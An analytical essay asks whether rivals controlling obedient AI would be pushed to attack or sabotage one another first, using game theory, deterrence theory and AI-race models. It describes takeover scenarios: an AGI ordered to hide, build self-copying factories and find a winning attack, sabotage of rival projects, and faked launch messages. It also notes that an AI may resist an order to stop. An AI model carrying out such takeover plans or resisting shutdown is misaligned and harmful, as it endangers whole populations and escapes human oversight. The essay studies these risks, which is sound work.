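# Would controllers of obedient AI be pushed to strike first?

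## Obedient AI, postponed moral questions and the problem of rivals

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Most of the literature is about failure, where a powerful system works against everyone. A smaller part is about what would happen if alignment succeeded. Rival companies and governments would then each have AI that follows their orders. Some writers fear that these rivals would have reason to attack, sabotage or seize control early, before they could be sure of one another's intentions. These writers are concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches people at most mental tasks, or superintelligence, which far exceeds them at nearly all.

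### Two meanings of "aligned"

The narrower meaning comes from Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), he called an AI aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. This definition covers the AI's motives but not its skill. An AI that buys apples because it wrongly believes its operator prefers them to oranges has made a mistake but is still aligned. Working out which actions are right is a separate problem under this definition. Researchers call alignment in this sense intent alignment. An "obedient AI" is a system that has it, and the controller is the person, company or government whose instructions the system follows. An AI has value alignment if it pursues good outcomes by its own values, whoever gives the orders.

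Suppose a head of government tells an AI to disable a neighbouring country's largest AI data centre tonight. An obedient AI works out what the order means. It might ask whether deaths among the night shift are acceptable and warn that the neighbour could retaliate, but it attacks if told to go ahead. A value-aligned AI considers whether the attack would make the world better. It may refuse, no matter who insists. It may also attack without an order if it judges the neighbour's project dangerous enough. Whether an attack happens therefore depends mostly on the controller if the AI is obedient, and on the values its builders managed to give it if it is value-aligned.

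Seth Herd, an alignment researcher who writes on the forum LessWrong, uses a still narrower notion. When a post there, *Intent alignment seems incoherent*, objected that the term is unclear, Herd replied that it should mean roughly following instructions as the person giving them intended. *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (Herd, May 2024) compares such an AI to a good employee, who would not arrange a month's cover for the boss without asking, even if certain that the boss deep down wanted a holiday. A reader of Herd's *Conflating value alignment and intent alignment is causing confusion* (September 2024) objected that the two kinds of alignment lie on a continuum, because an obedient AI with enough common sense would end up serving its controller's deepest long-term values. That may well be true, but other people need not share those values.

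Herd expects the first AGI to be obedient, partly for reasons that have little to do with whether obedience is better. Everyone by definition prefers their own values to humanity's aggregate, so the people who run AI projects would rather have a machine that serves theirs. Obedience also looks easier to build, because it doesn't require writing down human values precisely, which nobody knows how to do. A rough grasp of instructions may be enough to start with, because the controller can ask the AI what it understood, correct it, and shut it down while it is still weak. In 2024 Herd thought language models already understood what people meant more than 90% of the time. All this assumes that takeoff, the passage from near-human to superhuman AI, lasts months or years. Herd concedes that the approach might fail if takeoff is fast. The essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*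 also takes safe instruction-following as the goal, on the grounds that it tolerates more error.

A year later, Herd (2025), in *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, noted that developers train models toward roughly four objectives at once: predicting the training data, following instructions, refusing harmful requests and solving hard problems. This mixture might not make a model purely obedient. An AI that aims to complete its last instruction also has a reason to resist the next one, including an order to stop. Herd came to think that obedience is harder to achieve than it had seemed, and even more likely to be what developers try. A model that refuses to help with an attack makes a first strike harder, but I would not rely heavily on such refusals, because a controller who owns the model can usually retrain it.

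If obedient AI comes first, humans could leave the deep moral questions open for a time. They would stay in charge and use AI for near-term improvements that are easy to agree on while they work out what a good long-run future would be. Some philosophers call this period of safety the long reflection. Only afterwards would humans hand authority to an AI with values of its own, or take any other irreversible step. The plan is attractive because an ethical error built into an independent superintelligence might be permanent, while a controller can countermand an order. In some versions the rivals need not even stop competing, since each can leave its AI to guard its interests while the people think. But the plan requires every controller to refrain from attacking for a long time, and Herd's May 2024 post lists human power struggles as the difficulty that obedience makes worse. States might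 use violence and espionage to compete for control of such systems. Herd would not want to be the person whose orders an AGI follows, because the job would make its holder a target.

### Fear between rivals

Scholars of international relations have studied this kind of fear since the start of the nuclear age. *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (Herz, 1950) describes groups that live side by side with no authority above them. Each worries that the others will attack or dominate it, so it gathers power to be safe. That makes the others less safe, so they gather power too. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the definition that later writers quote, which is that much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe.

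Jervis contrasts this with life inside a country, where a person can put bars on the windows without alarming law-abiding neighbours. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such fleet could also raid coasts, block trade and cut off colonies. Before the First World War the foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, complained that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls the British position half correct. Germany's navy was indeed aimed at Britain, but German colonies and trade were already vulnerable to the British navy. The dilemma can arise even when neither side wants a war.

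Scholars disagree about how often the security dilemma makes states compete. Jervis thought that its severity varies, depending chiefly on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, argues that great powers are always caught in it and that it almost invariably makes them compete. If Jervis is right, its severity will depend heavily on technical facts about how AI changes warfare. If Rosato is right, great powers armed with obedient AI are almost certain to compete, although competition can stop well short of war. AI seems likely to worsen the dilemma on at least one of Jervis's two variables, by making defensive and offensive weapons harder to tell apart, because a system that can find the holes in its owner's networks in order to patch them can also find the holes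 in a rival's.

Strategists separate two kinds of first strike. An attacker strikes preemptively when it believes the other side is about to attack. The usual example is Israel's 1967 strike on Egyptian forces massing in the Sinai. A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, when no threat is imminent, as when Israel bombed Iraq's Osiraq reactor in 1981. Preemption has far more defenders. Jervis quotes Bismarck calling preventive war "committing suicide from fear of death", but also saying that no government which thinks war inevitable would be so foolish as to let the enemy choose the moment. Bombing a rival's half-finished AGI project would seem to be preventive. The attacker could answer that a finished AGI might strike within hours and without visible preparation, so waiting for an imminent threat would mean waiting too long.

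A rival's future strength is so alarming in this case because it could amount to a decisive strategic advantage. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used this phrase for a lead in technology and other assets big enough to allow complete world domination. In most arms races the side that falls behind can hope to catch up, but here it might never get the chance, and the winner's values or rule could become impossible to displace.

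### Herd's argument

*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (Herd, August 2024) combines these points into a short chain of reasoning. Herd knew of good arguments that the outcome is not inevitable but still found it "frighteningly likely". The steps are listed below, each with the question that would test it.

1. The first AGIs take orders. Their controllers like power and prefer their own values, and obedience is the easier target. What follows depends on who the controllers are, since a company and a state have different means of attack and different things to lose, and on whether obedience changes how they treat each other.

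2. The controllers probably do not stop other projects. An action that removes the danger from all other AI projects for a long time is a pivotal act, in the field's jargon. In a slow takeoff, Herd argues, an early AGI could do nothing exotic. It would have to hack into rival projects to sabotage them and then keep up elaborate monitoring, and the attempt could fail or escalate to nuclear war. The people in charge might also lack the nerve. Could anyone carry out such an act at a tolerable cost?

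3. AGI spreads, and it becomes capable of recursive self-improvement, meaning that it redesigns itself to be more capable and then uses the new ability to do so again. Herd spends few words on this step, which follows fairly directly if nobody has prevented it. Threats of sabotage against new projects might break it, and so might an agreement between states.

4. Someone orders a takeover. The controller tells the AGI to hide, to build factories that can copy themselves (underground, or far from Earth if necessary), and to keep improving until it finds an attack that works with an acceptable amount of violence. One such order is enough. The test is whether controllers who would rather live in peace could also be driven to give it, and what they would have to believe about the lives at stake.

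5. Whoever moves first probably wins. Setting off explosions by surprise is easier than stopping them, Herd writes, and the attacker's abilities would be growing exponentially while the victims waited. The possible methods include drone or missile strikes on rival controllers and their data centres, and faked messages that set off nuclear launches. Here the question is what a first strike would have to destroy, and whether the attacker could know beforehand that it would work.

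Herd compares the resulting situation to a Prisoner's Dilemma with many players, in which each player does better by attacking, whatever the others do, although all of them would prefer general peace to general war. When the game is repeated, players can do better by holding back, because an attack can be punished in the next round. Herd's version has only one round, since the loser cannot punish anyone, and the number of players keeps growing. Herd foresees extinction or a permanent dystopia, particularly if vicious people order the attack while better ones hope for peace.

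There is some tension between the second step and the last. If whoever attacks first wins, the first group to control an AGI could attack first and should be able to stop every other project. If stopping the other projects is too hard, it is less clear that a later attacker could win and stay on top. I think the steps can fit together in two ways. The earliest AGI may be too weak for a safe pivotal act, while a later one, after a period of self-improvement, is strong enough for a takeover. Or a strike might be feasible but so bloody that decent controllers put it off, which leaves it to someone with fewer scruples. Both readings make the argument more specific than it first appears, but neither comes with much evidence. The post is informal reasoning about machines that nobody had built, and the more exotic weapons it lists (altering the paths of asteroids, making the sun explode) are speculation.

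The argument also has five steps, and each one that could fail makes the whole less likely to hold. Herd attaches no probabilities to the steps. As an illustration, if each had an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones held, the chance that all five held would be about 33%. Someone could therefore find every step likely and still bet against the conclusion, but a 33% chance of something this serious would be little comfort.

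Two days after posting, Herd added an amendment that partly reverses the second step. The danger now seemed so obvious to Herd that the first group or groups to control AGI would probably attempt a pivotal act before fully self-improving AGI spread, even at considerable risk. Herd had already called it naive, in the original text, to expect governments not to grab world-changing power while they could. Under the amendment, the front-runner strikes early because the original argument looks convincing, whereas that argument had the most ruthless of many controllers attacking late.

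Herd found none of the readers' suggestions workable. After the discussion, Herd concluded that a handful of superintelligences under a few governments might coexist for a while, but not indefinitely unless the AIs devised ways of coordinating that no human has thought of. Herd considered nuclear deterrence the nearest precedent, and remarked that it has held so far with only nine participants. In 2025 Herd still thought that AGI would probably favour aggressive first movers, and that the only realistic way to limit its spread was for governments to take control of it early, perhaps with an agreement between the United States and China modelled on American and Russian cooperation against the spread of nuclear weapons.

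Herd's remaining hope is that the first people to talk with a superhuman AGI might grasp the danger, declare a worldwide moratorium on further AGI, promise to share the benefits broadly so that other governments go along, and have their own AGI enforce the ban with as little force as possible. They would then use it to solve value alignment, and launch an independent superintelligence before someone worse took over. This plan is much kinder than a surprise attack, but one group would still be using its AI to stop everyone else's, and would have to decide how much force is too much, who gets what share of the benefits, and whose values the final system should have.

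## Why rivals who prefer peace might still attack

Herd's comparison with a Prisoner's Dilemma holds only if every controller gains by attacking, whatever the others do. That may well be true of some controllers, but others would prefer peace. Scholars of war have described two ways in which even these controllers can end up fighting. Each side may attack because it fears a surprise attack by the other, or one side may expect to become much weaker and attack before that happens.

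### Fear of a surprise attack

Schelling (1958) gave the classic analysis of mutual fear in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, a RAND paper on whether two rational players could become victims of their own expectations about each other. The later book version (Schelling, 1980) begins with a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave. But the burglar may suspect that the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder thinks the burglar is about to shoot, and so on. Each therefore has a reason to fire first, purely in self-defence.

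A simple game shows how much fear it takes for a controller who prefers peace to attack. Two controllers each decide whether to wait or strike, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives one controller's payoffs, and the rival's are symmetric.

| | Rival waits | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Controller waits | 3 | 0 |
| Controller strikes | 2 | 1 |

Peace is the best outcome for both. Suppose the controller thinks the rival will strike with probability p. Waiting is then worth 3(1 − p), and striking is worth 2(1 − p) + p, or 2 − p. Waiting is better if p is below 1/2, and striking is better if p is above 1/2.

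That limit is fairly high, but it falls as the outcome of waiting while the rival strikes gets worse. If that outcome is worth −8 instead of 0, waiting is worth 3 − 11p and the limit drops to 1/10. A controller who puts the rival's chance of striking at 15% now attacks, although the rival is very probably peaceful and the controller likes peace as much as before. In general, if that outcome is worth −L, the limit is 1/(2 + L). A controller who thinks that losing to a rival's AI would be permanent might put L at 98 or more, and would then attack if the rival's chance of striking seemed just over 1%.

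Schelling used the same game with different payoffs (1, 0.5, 0 and −0.5) and asked whether each side's fear of attack would increase the other's. He gave each side a fixed chance of attacking even when it shouldn't, and let both sides know these chances. The chance could stand for an irrational leader, a wrong guess about what the other side wants, or an accidental launch. In the model, the likelihood of war either stays at the level set by these chances or jumps to certainty. The chances don't compound as each side worries about the other's worry. If each side has a 20% chance of attacking wrongly, planning to wait is worth 2.28 on the table's scale when the rival also plans to wait, while attacking is worth 1.8, so both still choose to wait. If each has an 80% chance, waiting is worth only 1.08 and attacking is worth 1.2, so both attack.

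One unreliable side is enough to make both attack. If one side has an 80% chance of attacking wrongly and the other has a 20% chance, the steadier side attacks in self-defence. The erratic side can see this coming, so it attacks too.

This means that moderate suspicion can last without getting worse, which is somewhat reassuring, but also that a situation could look stable until shortly before it collapsed. The model's weakest assumption when applied to AI is that both sides know the true chances. Controllers of secret projects would have to guess, and one who guessed too high could attack a rival who was well within the limit.

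The risk of being attacked grows over time. In a variant where the players take turns, Schelling found that each side has to add up the other's chances of attacking over all future turns. If a rival has a 2% chance of striking in any year, the chance that it strikes within six years is about 11%. That is above the limit of 1/10, so a controller who expects to be exposed for that long would rather strike at once. With the milder limit of 1/2, it takes 35 years to reach that point. These calculations include only the final outcome. A real government would also value the years of peace before it, so it would be willing to wait longer than the players in the model. But a plan to postpone the deep moral questions may need decades of peace, and controllers who would accept a risk for one year might not accept it for that long.

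A controller can gain by being less able to surprise the rival. If the rival is always ready, striking brings only 1 whether the rival waits or not, so waiting is better as long as the probability that the rival will strike is below 2/3. The rival knows this and has less to fear. Schelling compares the two sides to business partners who don't quite trust each other and put two padlocks on the vault, and says that if one partner can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it.

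### A prisoner's dilemma or a problem of trust

The game in the table is what game theorists call a trust dilemma. It has two stable outcomes, because a controller does best by waiting if the rival waits and by striking if the rival strikes. Both sides prefer the outcome in which they both wait, but each needs confidence that the other will wait too. If the payoff for striking a waiting rival rose from 2 to 4, the game would become a Prisoner's Dilemma. Striking would then be better than waiting whatever the rival did, and even a controller who was certain of the rival's good intentions would attack.

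Herd chose the first description. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue for the second in *The Manhattan Trap*, although their game is about racing to build superintelligence, not armed strikes. They oppose a US crash programme like the one that built the atomic bomb. They accept its supporters' premises that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states are well informed and care most about survival, but argue that even the winner of a race would then be in danger. Rivals would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. A system able to defeat the great powers might escape its builders' control. If it stayed under control, the few people giving it orders could overthrow their own country's institutions.

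Katzke and Futerman give each state a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race to build. If only one builds, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, holding back is the better choice unless the chance that the rival will build exceeds 8/9, so a state could be very suspicious of its rival and still hold back.

The figures are only illustrative, and success at alignment would change them. An obedient AI doesn't escape its controller, which removes one of the three dangers. Another, concentrated power, is a disaster for citizens but may look like a benefit to the person who would hold it. A controller who sees it that way faces only the danger of war, which makes the case for calling the race a trust dilemma much weaker. In an example from the same paper, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build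 one if the United States does not. A state that puts survival first goes ahead, because 10% is the smaller risk. If obedience cuts the 10% to zero, any chance that China will build one is reason enough to go ahead, unless doing so would itself start a war.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) derives the condition that separates the two games. In its model, two countries each choose careful or accelerated development of AGI. The first to succeed gets A and the other gets B. Two equally fast countries have equal chances of being first, but a careful country facing an accelerating one has a smaller chance, x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which stands for dangers such as misuse, uncontrolled AI and war between great powers. The race is a Prisoner's Dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. If it is smaller, careful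 development by both is stable as long as each expects the other to be careful.

For example, suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3. If both countries are careful, each can expect 60. A country that accelerates alone has a 70% chance of coming first and can expect 76 minus c. If c is below 16, it is tempted to accelerate. Otherwise, it holds back as long as its rival does. Whether Herd or Katzke and Futerman are right depends on how large the prize is compared with the shared danger, and on what controllers believe about both. Obedient AI lowers c, but not to zero, since people can still misuse it or fight over it.

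Abraham and colleagues also studied a version in which the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives at a random time. Careful development can last if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and if, until it does, the countries do better when all are careful than when all rush. As AGI comes closer, fewer rounds remain for a rival to punish cheating, and the situation becomes more like Herd's one-round game.

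Whether rivals face a trust dilemma or a Prisoner's Dilemma affects how much good advice would help. A reader of *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argued that every controller would have superhuman advice, and that a well-designed AI would warn its controller if an order was going to end in disaster. In a trust dilemma, such advice could help a lot, because the advisers could look for ways to show each side that the other is holding off, and both sides would want them to succeed. But in a true Prisoner's Dilemma, an honest adviser that considered only its controller's interests would recommend attacking.

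Controllers also need not all be playing the same game, since most might prefer peace while some prefer conquest. The peaceful ones cannot be sure which are which, and their estimate of how many would-be conquerors there are affects the probability p in the first game. A few ruthless controllers, or just the suspicion that they exist, could therefore push the peaceful ones past the point at which they would attack.

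### More controllers

Herd thought the danger would grow with the number of controllers, and a simple calculation supports this. If each controller independently has a 2% chance of attacking in any year, the chance that at least one of two controllers attacks within ten years is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. With nine controllers, the present number of nuclear-armed states, it is 1 − 0.98^90, or about 84%.

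Independence is a strong assumption and can cause errors in both directions. The same events could sway many controllers at once, since a breakthrough in attack methods would frighten all of them and a good defence would calm them. In the extreme case, where all nine attack in the same year or none does, the ten-year chance of an attack is only 18%, the same as for a single controller. Shared causes like these make it less likely that anyone attacks, but more likely that many attack at once.

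Fear could instead raise the risk, because each controller's 2% chance of attacking in a given year may itself grow with the number of rivals. With eight rivals, the chance that at least one of them attacks somebody in a given year is 15%, which is above the limit of 1/10 in the nervous version of the first game. If any attack would endanger everyone, peaceful controllers might then strike out of fear, and the estimate of 84% would be too low. This is only a rough indication, because the limit comes from a game with two players, and striking eight rivals at once is surely harder than striking one.

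Another reader of Herd's post thought that having more rivals would be safer, because everyone else would naturally ally against an aggressor. That seems right if the others could still hit back after a first strike.

The nuclear record is also evidence against the 2% figure. North Korea became the ninth nuclear-armed state in 2006. If each of the nine had had an independent 2% chance per year of launching a nuclear attack, the chance of no such attack in the following twenty years would have been below 3%. The real risk was probably much smaller. But nuclear states can usually retaliate, so their restraint is weak evidence of how controllers would behave if striking first could disarm everyone else.

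### A decline in power

Rivals can also go to war without surprise or misunderstanding. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) begins with the puzzle that, because war is destructive, there should always be some settlement both sides prefer to fighting. Imagine two states in dispute over something worth 100. The stronger has an 80% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 in the fighting, whoever won. By fighting, the stronger can expect 70 and the weaker 10. Any peaceful division that gives the stronger state between 70 and 90 is better for both. Fearon argued that essentially two things can keep rational leaders from agreeing on one. The first is private information about strength and resolve, together with reasons to lie about it. The second is a commitment problem, where a side cannot make a believable promise because it will later gain by breaking it.

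AI makes private information a serious problem. Satellites can photograph a data centre, but they can't show which algorithms are running in it or how capable an unreleased model is. Spies reduce the uncertainty somewhat, but two governments could still easily disagree about who is ahead and by how much, and then fail to agree on terms.

Better information can also make war more likely. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives the example of Britain in the 1930s. The government made concessions while it was unsure how much Hitler wanted, and became more willing to fight as it grew more certain that no acceptable concession would satisfy him. Similarly, an accurate report that a rival is a few months from overwhelming superiority could make an attack more likely.

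The commitment problem is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose states A and B divide 1 unit of benefits in every period. Each values a benefit in the next period at 0.9 of the same benefit now, so the whole stream is worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. A war would permanently decide who gets the whole stream, and each side would lose 0.04 per period to the damage. A has a 50% chance of winning today, so fighting now is worth (0.5 − 0.04) × 10 = 4.6 to A. But A's chance of winning will fall in the next period and then stay low.

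To keep the peace, B can offer A the whole unit in this period. It can't offer much more, because it will be stronger next period and can then reopen the bargain. Suppose B dictates the terms from then on and leaves A only what A could get by fighting. If A's chance of winning has fallen to 45% by then, A gets (0.45 − 0.04) × 10 = 4.1, which is worth 3.69 today. With the first unit added, peace is worth 4.69, and A accepts it. If the chance has fallen to 5%, peace is worth only 1.09, and A fights now.

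B might offer more than this. Powell shows that B can credibly promise at most what remains after it keeps as much as it could win by force. If it promised more, B would later do better by going to war than by keeping its word. The larger offer raises the value of peace to A but does not change A's decision in either case.

| A's later chance of winning | Fighting now | Peace if B dictates later terms | Peace if B gives all it can credibly promise |
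|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 4.6 | 4.69 | 5.41 |
| 5% | 4.6 | 1.09 | 1.81 |

The tipping point is 44% if B dictates the terms and 36% if B is as generous as it can credibly be. When war does this little damage, A needs to foresee a fall of only 6 to 14 percentage points to attack. Neither state wants conquest or is mistaken about anything. A permanent equal division would be worth 5 to each, which is more than either gets from a war today. A turns it down only because it cannot hold B to it.

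The speed of A's decline matters as much as its size. If A's chance fell from 50% to 5% by one point per period, B could always offer enough in the current period to make fighting a bad choice. Powell's general condition is that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power within one period is larger than the surplus the two sides save by not fighting. A more destructive war increases this surplus. With a cost of 0.45 per period instead of 0.04, fighting is worth only 0.5 to A, less than the single unit B can hand over at once, so peace returns even if A's chance is about to fall to 5%. A stops fighting at a cost somewhere between 0.19 and 0.40 per period, depending on how generous B will be.

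Powell also connects this reasoning to surprise attacks. A state that keeps talking gives its opponent the chance to strike first, which amounts to a sudden shift of power towards the opponent. Suppose war would destroy a tenth of what is at stake. If striking first rather than second raises a state's chance of victory by more than about 11 percentage points, no division of the stakes will keep both sides from attacking. If war would destroy half, a peaceful division would exist even if the first striker were certain to win. This condition leaves out the accidents and suspicions in Schelling's model, so it shows when a first strike is tempting even to a state that knows exactly what its rival wants.

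The problem is worse when states are bargaining over a source of power, as they were over Czechoslovakia in 1938, because a state that makes a concession is weaker in the next round of talks. In a model of Fearon's that Powell analyses, states make a long series of concessions without war if each small concession shifts power only slightly. War can come when a single concession, such as giving up a mountain pass, shifts power a lot. Computing power might work the same way. A country could perhaps give up some of its AI chips without much risk, but not so many that it had too few for rapid AI self-improvement.

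### Why AI could make promises worthless

A country that builds superintelligence first may gain a decisive strategic advantage, and the others know it. Governments usually keep their agreements partly because other states can punish violations by withdrawing trade, ending military cooperation or fighting. These threats would not restrain a country that had become stronger than all the others combined, so it would keep its earlier promises only if it wanted to. In the example, A's later chance of winning falls to roughly zero within a period or two.

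In this case, the rivals object to what the superintelligence would let its owner do, not to the superintelligence itself. If the leading country could guarantee that it would leave them alone and share the new wealth, they would be foolish to risk a nuclear war to stop it. Ways to make such a guarantee credible are therefore very valuable. Without a credible guarantee, even a government that trusted the leading country's current leaders would have to wonder about their successors.

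Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion, and name three conditions under which a superintelligence project would not carry a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not understand what is at stake, they might not know how far along it is, or they might expect to win the race themselves. The first is hard to reconcile with the belief that they are racing. The second is hard to meet because others can observe the enormous amounts of power and equipment such a project needs. The third requires a race so close that neither side has time for caution. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about an AI race in which the runners-up regularly fought the leader. A war game is weak evidence about real governments, but it does show that people playing the losing side find the idea of attacking natural.

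The argument may apply to fewer countries than it seems to, because it requires a declining side that still has a decent chance of winning. In the example above, a state with a 10% chance today would get only 0.6 from fighting, and B could easily offer it enough to keep the peace. Most countries are in that position relative to the United States or China, and would gain little from a full-scale war however much they feared the future. The argument does fit the great powers, particularly if they can use a limited attack that costs much less than a general war. But the costs of a nuclear war between them might well exceed the threshold of 0.40, in which case the declining side would give in.

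Peace in this model depends on the rising state, B, handing over large benefits now to make up for what its rival will lose later. Recent policy has mostly done the opposite. Abraham and colleagues note that successive American administrations have used export controls and investment restrictions to keep important technologies from their competitors. Such measures may slow a competitor down, but they also leave it with less to lose by fighting.

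### Deploying first instead of attacking first

Fear of a rival can also lead a controller to rush its own AI into use. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calls this preemption, although it involves no attack. In Tan's scenario, two states are close to AGI, and either can deploy it before it is safe. If the AGI turns out to be aligned, the state that deploys first gets nearly everything. If it is misaligned, both states suffer the same catastrophe. Tan finds a "suicide region" in which each state deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so.

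Let V be the value of the prize, π the chance that the AGI is aligned, D the loss each state would suffer from ruin, I the cost of the project and S the share of the prize that goes to the follower. The leader's expected payoff is (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the follower's is SπV − (1 − π)D. The ruin term, (1 − π)D, cancels when a state compares the two, so leading is better than following whenever V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π). Deployment has a positive expected payoff for the leader only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π), which can be far higher. The suicide region is the range of V between these two thresholds.

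For example, suppose the follower gets none of the prize, π is 0.8, D is 100 and I is 1. A state prefers leading to following if the prize is worth more than 1.25, but deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than 26.25. With a prize of 10, the leader can expect −13 and the follower −20, so each state would rather be the one to deploy. If D rises to 1,000, the lower threshold stays at 1.25 and the upper one rises to about 251. Tan infers that a bigger catastrophe does not deter the racers and only widens the range of prizes for which they race at an expected loss. On this view, even a limited AI disaster, which many people hope would serve as a warning, would do little to slow the race.

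This depends on leaving out the best option, which is for both states to wait. A state in the model chooses only between leading and following, because Tan assumes the rival will accelerate anyway. If both states wait, each gets 0 in the example, which is much better than −13. They would probably get more than 0, since in the model the chance of alignment rises with the time spent on safety research. Once both can wait, the situation is a trust dilemma again. If a simultaneous rush gives each side an even chance of coming first, waiting is better as long as the rival's chance of deploying is below about 79%. With D at 1,000, the limit rises to 98%. A larger catastrophe therefore does deter, as long as each state still thinks the other might wait.

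Tan acknowledges that Abraham and colleagues reach a different result, in which a high enough shared danger makes cooperation stable, but says they describe the choice before the race begins. That distinction is reasonable, but the equations compare payoffs at a single moment and don't specify when a race has gone too far to stop. As evidence, Tan cites the United States and China speeding up in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of extinction. But the people in charge may not have believed the warnings, in which case they were not knowingly racing at a loss.

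The result also depends on the other assumptions. If the follower gets half of the prize, no state gains by leading and the suicide region disappears. Equal ruin is plausible if an AI escapes everyone's control, but much less plausible in a deliberate attack, because the attacker plans for the victim to suffer most. A state that doesn't attack also avoids the losses from the war it would have started, so those losses do count in its decision.

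Most importantly for obedient AI, the suicide region vanishes if alignment is certain. When π is 1, the term for ruin is zero, and any prize worth racing for is also worth having. Tan's model therefore describes the period before anyone has solved alignment better than the period after. But if only one controller has solved it, and the rival's AGI would still have a 20% chance of causing ruin, the safer controller has an extra reason to go first. Tan calls this a "saviour premium", and it grows with D. With the figures above, the safer controller loses 20 if it lets the rival deploy, but only 1 if it deploys first, even if the prize is worthless. Even an entirely peaceful controller in that position could feel obliged to deploy first, or to make sure that the rival never deploys.

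## When a first strike would succeed

Even a frightened controller has little reason to strike first without a realistic chance of success. The chance required is higher the worse failure would be, and lower the worse waiting would be. Suppose a controller values a successful strike at 100, lasting peace at 60, and a failed strike that brings nuclear retaliation at −1,000. If s is the chance of success, striking has an expected value of 100s − 1,000(1 − s), which beats peace only if s is above about 96%. A controller who expects a rival to take everything soon might value waiting at 0 instead of 60, and would strike if s were above about 91%. One who feared something far worse, and valued waiting at −500, would strike if s were above about 45%.

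### Where attackers have the advantage

Nuclear weapons are strongly offence-dominant, which means attacking with them is easier than defending against them. Yet only nine states have them after eighty years, because making them takes scarce uranium and a long, expensive effort that is hard to hide. If anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with a few household materials, agreements to limit the weapons would probably have failed. So an offence-dominant weapon makes a first strike much more tempting if it is also cheap, or if its owner can build it in secret. Otherwise, rivals have time to copy it, ban it or destroy the factories that make it.

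AI could also give an attacker an advantage when the weapons themselves don't favour offence. In some contests, a slightly cleverer side can beat a much better supplied one. If two AIs each command a fleet of drones, the more intelligent one might win with half as many aircraft, or numbers might matter more than tactics. If intelligence matters more than resources, a country with a slightly inferior AI is in danger however many soldiers and factories it has. Otherwise, a coalition of countries with inferior AIs could hold off the leader.

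A first strike therefore looks promising if conflict favours the attacker or the more intelligent side, and if the weapons are cheap or easy to hide. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the policy researcher Govind Pimpale asks similar questions about each possible route to world domination. For example, a biological weapon needs a laboratory, while a cyberweapon needs only a computer. Pimpale also asks how long someone would need to control a superintelligence to take over the world with it, since a rogue employee might have only a few hours.

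Some AI safety writers think these conditions are almost certain to hold somewhere. The attacker chooses where to attack, so the defender has to be safe everywhere, including against kinds of attack that nobody has thought of yet. If there are twenty possible kinds, and each has an independent 10% chance of beating every defence, the chance that at least one does is 88%. New AI models also keep making more kinds of attack possible, so defenders who have the advantage one year may lose it the next.

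The history of war gives reasons to doubt that a first strike would succeed. Russia had many ways to attack Ukraine but failed to conquer it. German submarines did enormous damage to Allied shipping in the First World War, but Germany still lost. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* concludes that first-mover advantages from AGI are easy to overstate, because competition forces armies to adapt in ways that would deny easy victories even to a perfect intelligence. One possible reply is that Russia wanted to rule Ukraine, not annihilate it, and has had the weapons to annihilate it all along. Another is that people rarely fight wars that one side would obviously win, so the historical record consists mostly of even contests.

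Both replies have some force, but the first concedes a lot. An attacker may need only one gap in the defences to do terrible harm, but to win safely it has to succeed on every front from which the victim could hit back. If there are four such fronts and the attacker has an independent 50% chance on each, it wins on all four only about 6% of the time. The weakest-front argument is therefore a much stronger reason to think that AI could make war catastrophic than to think that a careful controller could expect to gain from starting one.

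### Whether nuclear retaliation would survive

The biggest obstacle to a first strike is probably that a rival's nuclear weapons could survive it. Strategists call the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack a second-strike capability. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) regard the threat of such retaliation as central to how the United States and the Soviet Union avoided total war. The United States and China, today's leaders in AI, both have nuclear weapons.

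In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that AGI would undo the effects of nuclear weapons only if it let its owner either destroy all of an enemy's nuclear forces at once or stop almost every bomb the enemy sent. A smaller advantage would not be enough. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares conflict between nuclear states to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one.

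Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, reached a similar conclusion in a 2025 interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. They went through the main obstacles to a disarming strike. The table lists ways AI might help an attacker and how the defender might respond, with a few additions from Fearon.

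| Obstacle | How AI might help the attacker | How the defender could respond |
|---|---|---|
| Submarines | Combine sonar, magnetic and satellite data to pick out faint traces | Jam sensors, play recordings of submarines as decoys, patrol in home waters or large lakes |
| Mobile launchers | Search satellite images and intercepted signals to narrow down where they are | Cover roads with netting, build dummy vehicles, drive faster |
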